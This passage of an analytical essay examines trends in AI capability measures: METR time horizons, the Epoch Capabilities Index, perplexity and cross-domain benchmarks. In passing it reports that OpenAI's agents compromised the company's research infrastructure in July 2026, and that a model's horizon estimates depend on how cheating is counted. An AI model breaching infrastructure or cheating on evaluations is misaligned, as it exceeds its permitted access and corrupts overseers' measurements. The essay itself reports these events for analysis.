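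Naam also calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's figure. Part of this gap may arise because the estimates describe different people's time. METR's newcomers to a code repository took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers working in code they know, Mythos Preview's three hours would correspond to 10 to 37 minutes of their time. That adjustment would leave a factor of about two to seven unexplained. If that factor stays constant, it doesn't affect the growth rate.

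### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader check comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Like METR's method, it uses item response theory, but it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from AI results instead of human times. The expected score *s* of a system on a benchmark is

$$s = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(A - D)\big)$$

where *A* is the system's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones. One fit estimates all these numbers together. Systems that have taken both an old and a new benchmark show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch can add harder tests without starting a new scale.

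The scale has no upper end. Once a system has nearly mastered an easy benchmark, harder ones determine its place on the scale. Epoch AI gives more weight to the benchmarks that are most informative about a system. The index would still become unreliable if leading systems saturated all its tests, but saturating one would do little harm.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The units are arbitrary. When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation holds, the index rises in a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially and levels off when the horizon approaches a ceiling.

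The best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's horizons that October. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with six points a year for systems without reasoning training. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at a similar rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. The periods and tests differ, so the higher figure doesn't prove that growth has sped up again, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown.

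At five points per doubling, 14 points a year means doubling every 4.3 months. This is close to AISI's reading of METR's data, but some agreement is expected because the conversion comes from METR's horizons. The straightness of the line is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the conversion.

Epoch AI also compared how well different trend shapes predicted held-out data for four measures of progress. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and a set of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for systems with reasoning training and one for those without, predicted best across the three. On any single measure, other accelerating curves did about as well, so the comparison doesn't determine the growth rate.

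A slowdown would take time to show on the index. If progress halved, the record would rise by seven points a year instead of 14 and would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months. Epoch's 90% interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so one low score couldn't establish a slowdown. After a year, the gap would be seven points, and it would be hard to attribute several scores below the old trend to noise.

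#### How well it predicts METR's horizons

Aigazine reports that Epoch used the index to predict METR horizons with an *R*² of 0.92. Two quantities that both rise steadily over several years will correlate strongly even if their short-term changes are unrelated, so the high *R*² is limited evidence that short-term changes in the index and the horizons match.

Individual predictions have been less accurate. Epoch estimated a 50% horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while METR measured 4.8 hours on its original suite and 5.3 on the enlarged one. The error was about one doubling, or five points on the index. The model's score on the broader index was not as unusually high as its 50% horizon, which is consistent with a particular strength in METR's tasks or with a measurement that was too high.

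Later predictions are harder to check. Using the five-point rule, Naam expected 80% horizons of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend too heavily on how METR counts cheating to test the four-hour prediction.

A company's own version of the index can also shift when the company changes the tests. Anthropic used 11 evaluations to place Claude Opus 4.8 on its internal index, down from 25 for earlier launches. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the new plot changed slightly, so the conversion to METR horizons had to change too.

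In November 2026, METR also examined Anthropic's internal index and, according to Naam, estimated that it had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and cautions that the report uses data that aren't public. Naam attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public results to the company catching up with its rivals. METR's estimate is evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic, but one company's acceleration need not raise the record for the whole field.

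#### A component that went flat

Progress in one component can stop while the systems as a whole keep improving. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its models, measured before any training to reason or follow instructions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, though they are almost three years apart. Perplexity alone would therefore have shown a plateau while METR's 50% horizon rose from minutes to hours.

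Perplexity then improved strongly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The model by Ge and colleagues puts the inflection of base capability in November 2024. If perplexity is a fair measure of base capability, that capability was nearly flat before then and grew afterwards, which is the opposite of the pattern in their curve. This evidence is limited because the series covers one company, a change in how the models divide text into tokens can alter the values, and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. Ord also suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is an artefact of measurement.

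### Whether the trend is special to software

AISI's tasks are close to software engineering, and many benchmarks in Epoch's index test mathematics or programming, so agreement among them could reflect progress in a narrow group of skills. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, makes this objection to METR's result for Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that the system's techniques probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. He also calls 50% success a low bar.

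In 2025, METR tested whether its trend held elsewhere by calculating horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, so METR's own software tasks were typical of this group.

Other domains differed more in level or speed. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of that delay, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined in one benchmark. Tesla's self-driving software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year (a doubling time of 20 months), a fifth of the speed of METR's recent software trend. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, so a domain can progress slowly and still follow an exponential.

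The individual results are noisy. METR's method for converting overall scores to horizons assumes a slope of 0.6. When METR tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose true slope is much steeper, it made horizons appear to grow faster than they had. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best systems did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR could no longer measure their horizons reliably.

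The study addresses only part of Marcus's objection. It found the trend outside software, but mostly in tasks with easily checked answers. METR warns that benchmark tasks are easy to score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may choose benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Mertens and colleagues add useful evidence because they had experienced workers judge the answers to text-based office tasks, and horizons on those tasks also grew quickly. Neither study can show whether growth bent in 2026 unless someone repeats it on the same tasks with newer systems.

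### Which combinations would settle the reading

If the 50% horizon flattens near the length of a suite's longest tasks, that suggests the suite is saturated, provided the 80% horizon keeps growing, the Epoch index keeps gaining about 14 points a year, and scores on longer tests keep improving. If the index also flattened, the next step would be to check whether it still included tests that leading systems often fail.

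In a general slowdown, several series would slow within the same few months. The index might gain seven points a year, and METR's and AISI's time horizons might take eight or nine months to double at both 50% and 80% success. Progress on real work should slow too, with success rates on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rising less from one half-year to the next.

That combination still wouldn't prove that the technology had reached a limit. A long enough pause at several companies would also bend every chart at once, and growth could resume when it ended. OpenAI has already had a shorter pause. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI reported that new security restrictions in August then cut the computing power for experiments with its Astra models by a further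 59% in one week, though most of that capacity went to other models.

If progress slowed only in reliability on real tasks, benchmark horizons would keep growing at both thresholds. Success on long real tasks could also keep rising, while success on short ones stayed below 90% and the 80% horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's results up to October come closest to this pattern, but a changing mix of requests could also produce it. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI could keep a sample of requests from March, with the code and data as they were then, and give them to each new system. If success rose only on the long requests, the lag in reliability would be real. If it rose on the short ones too, the flat 80% horizon would have come from changes in what researchers delegate.
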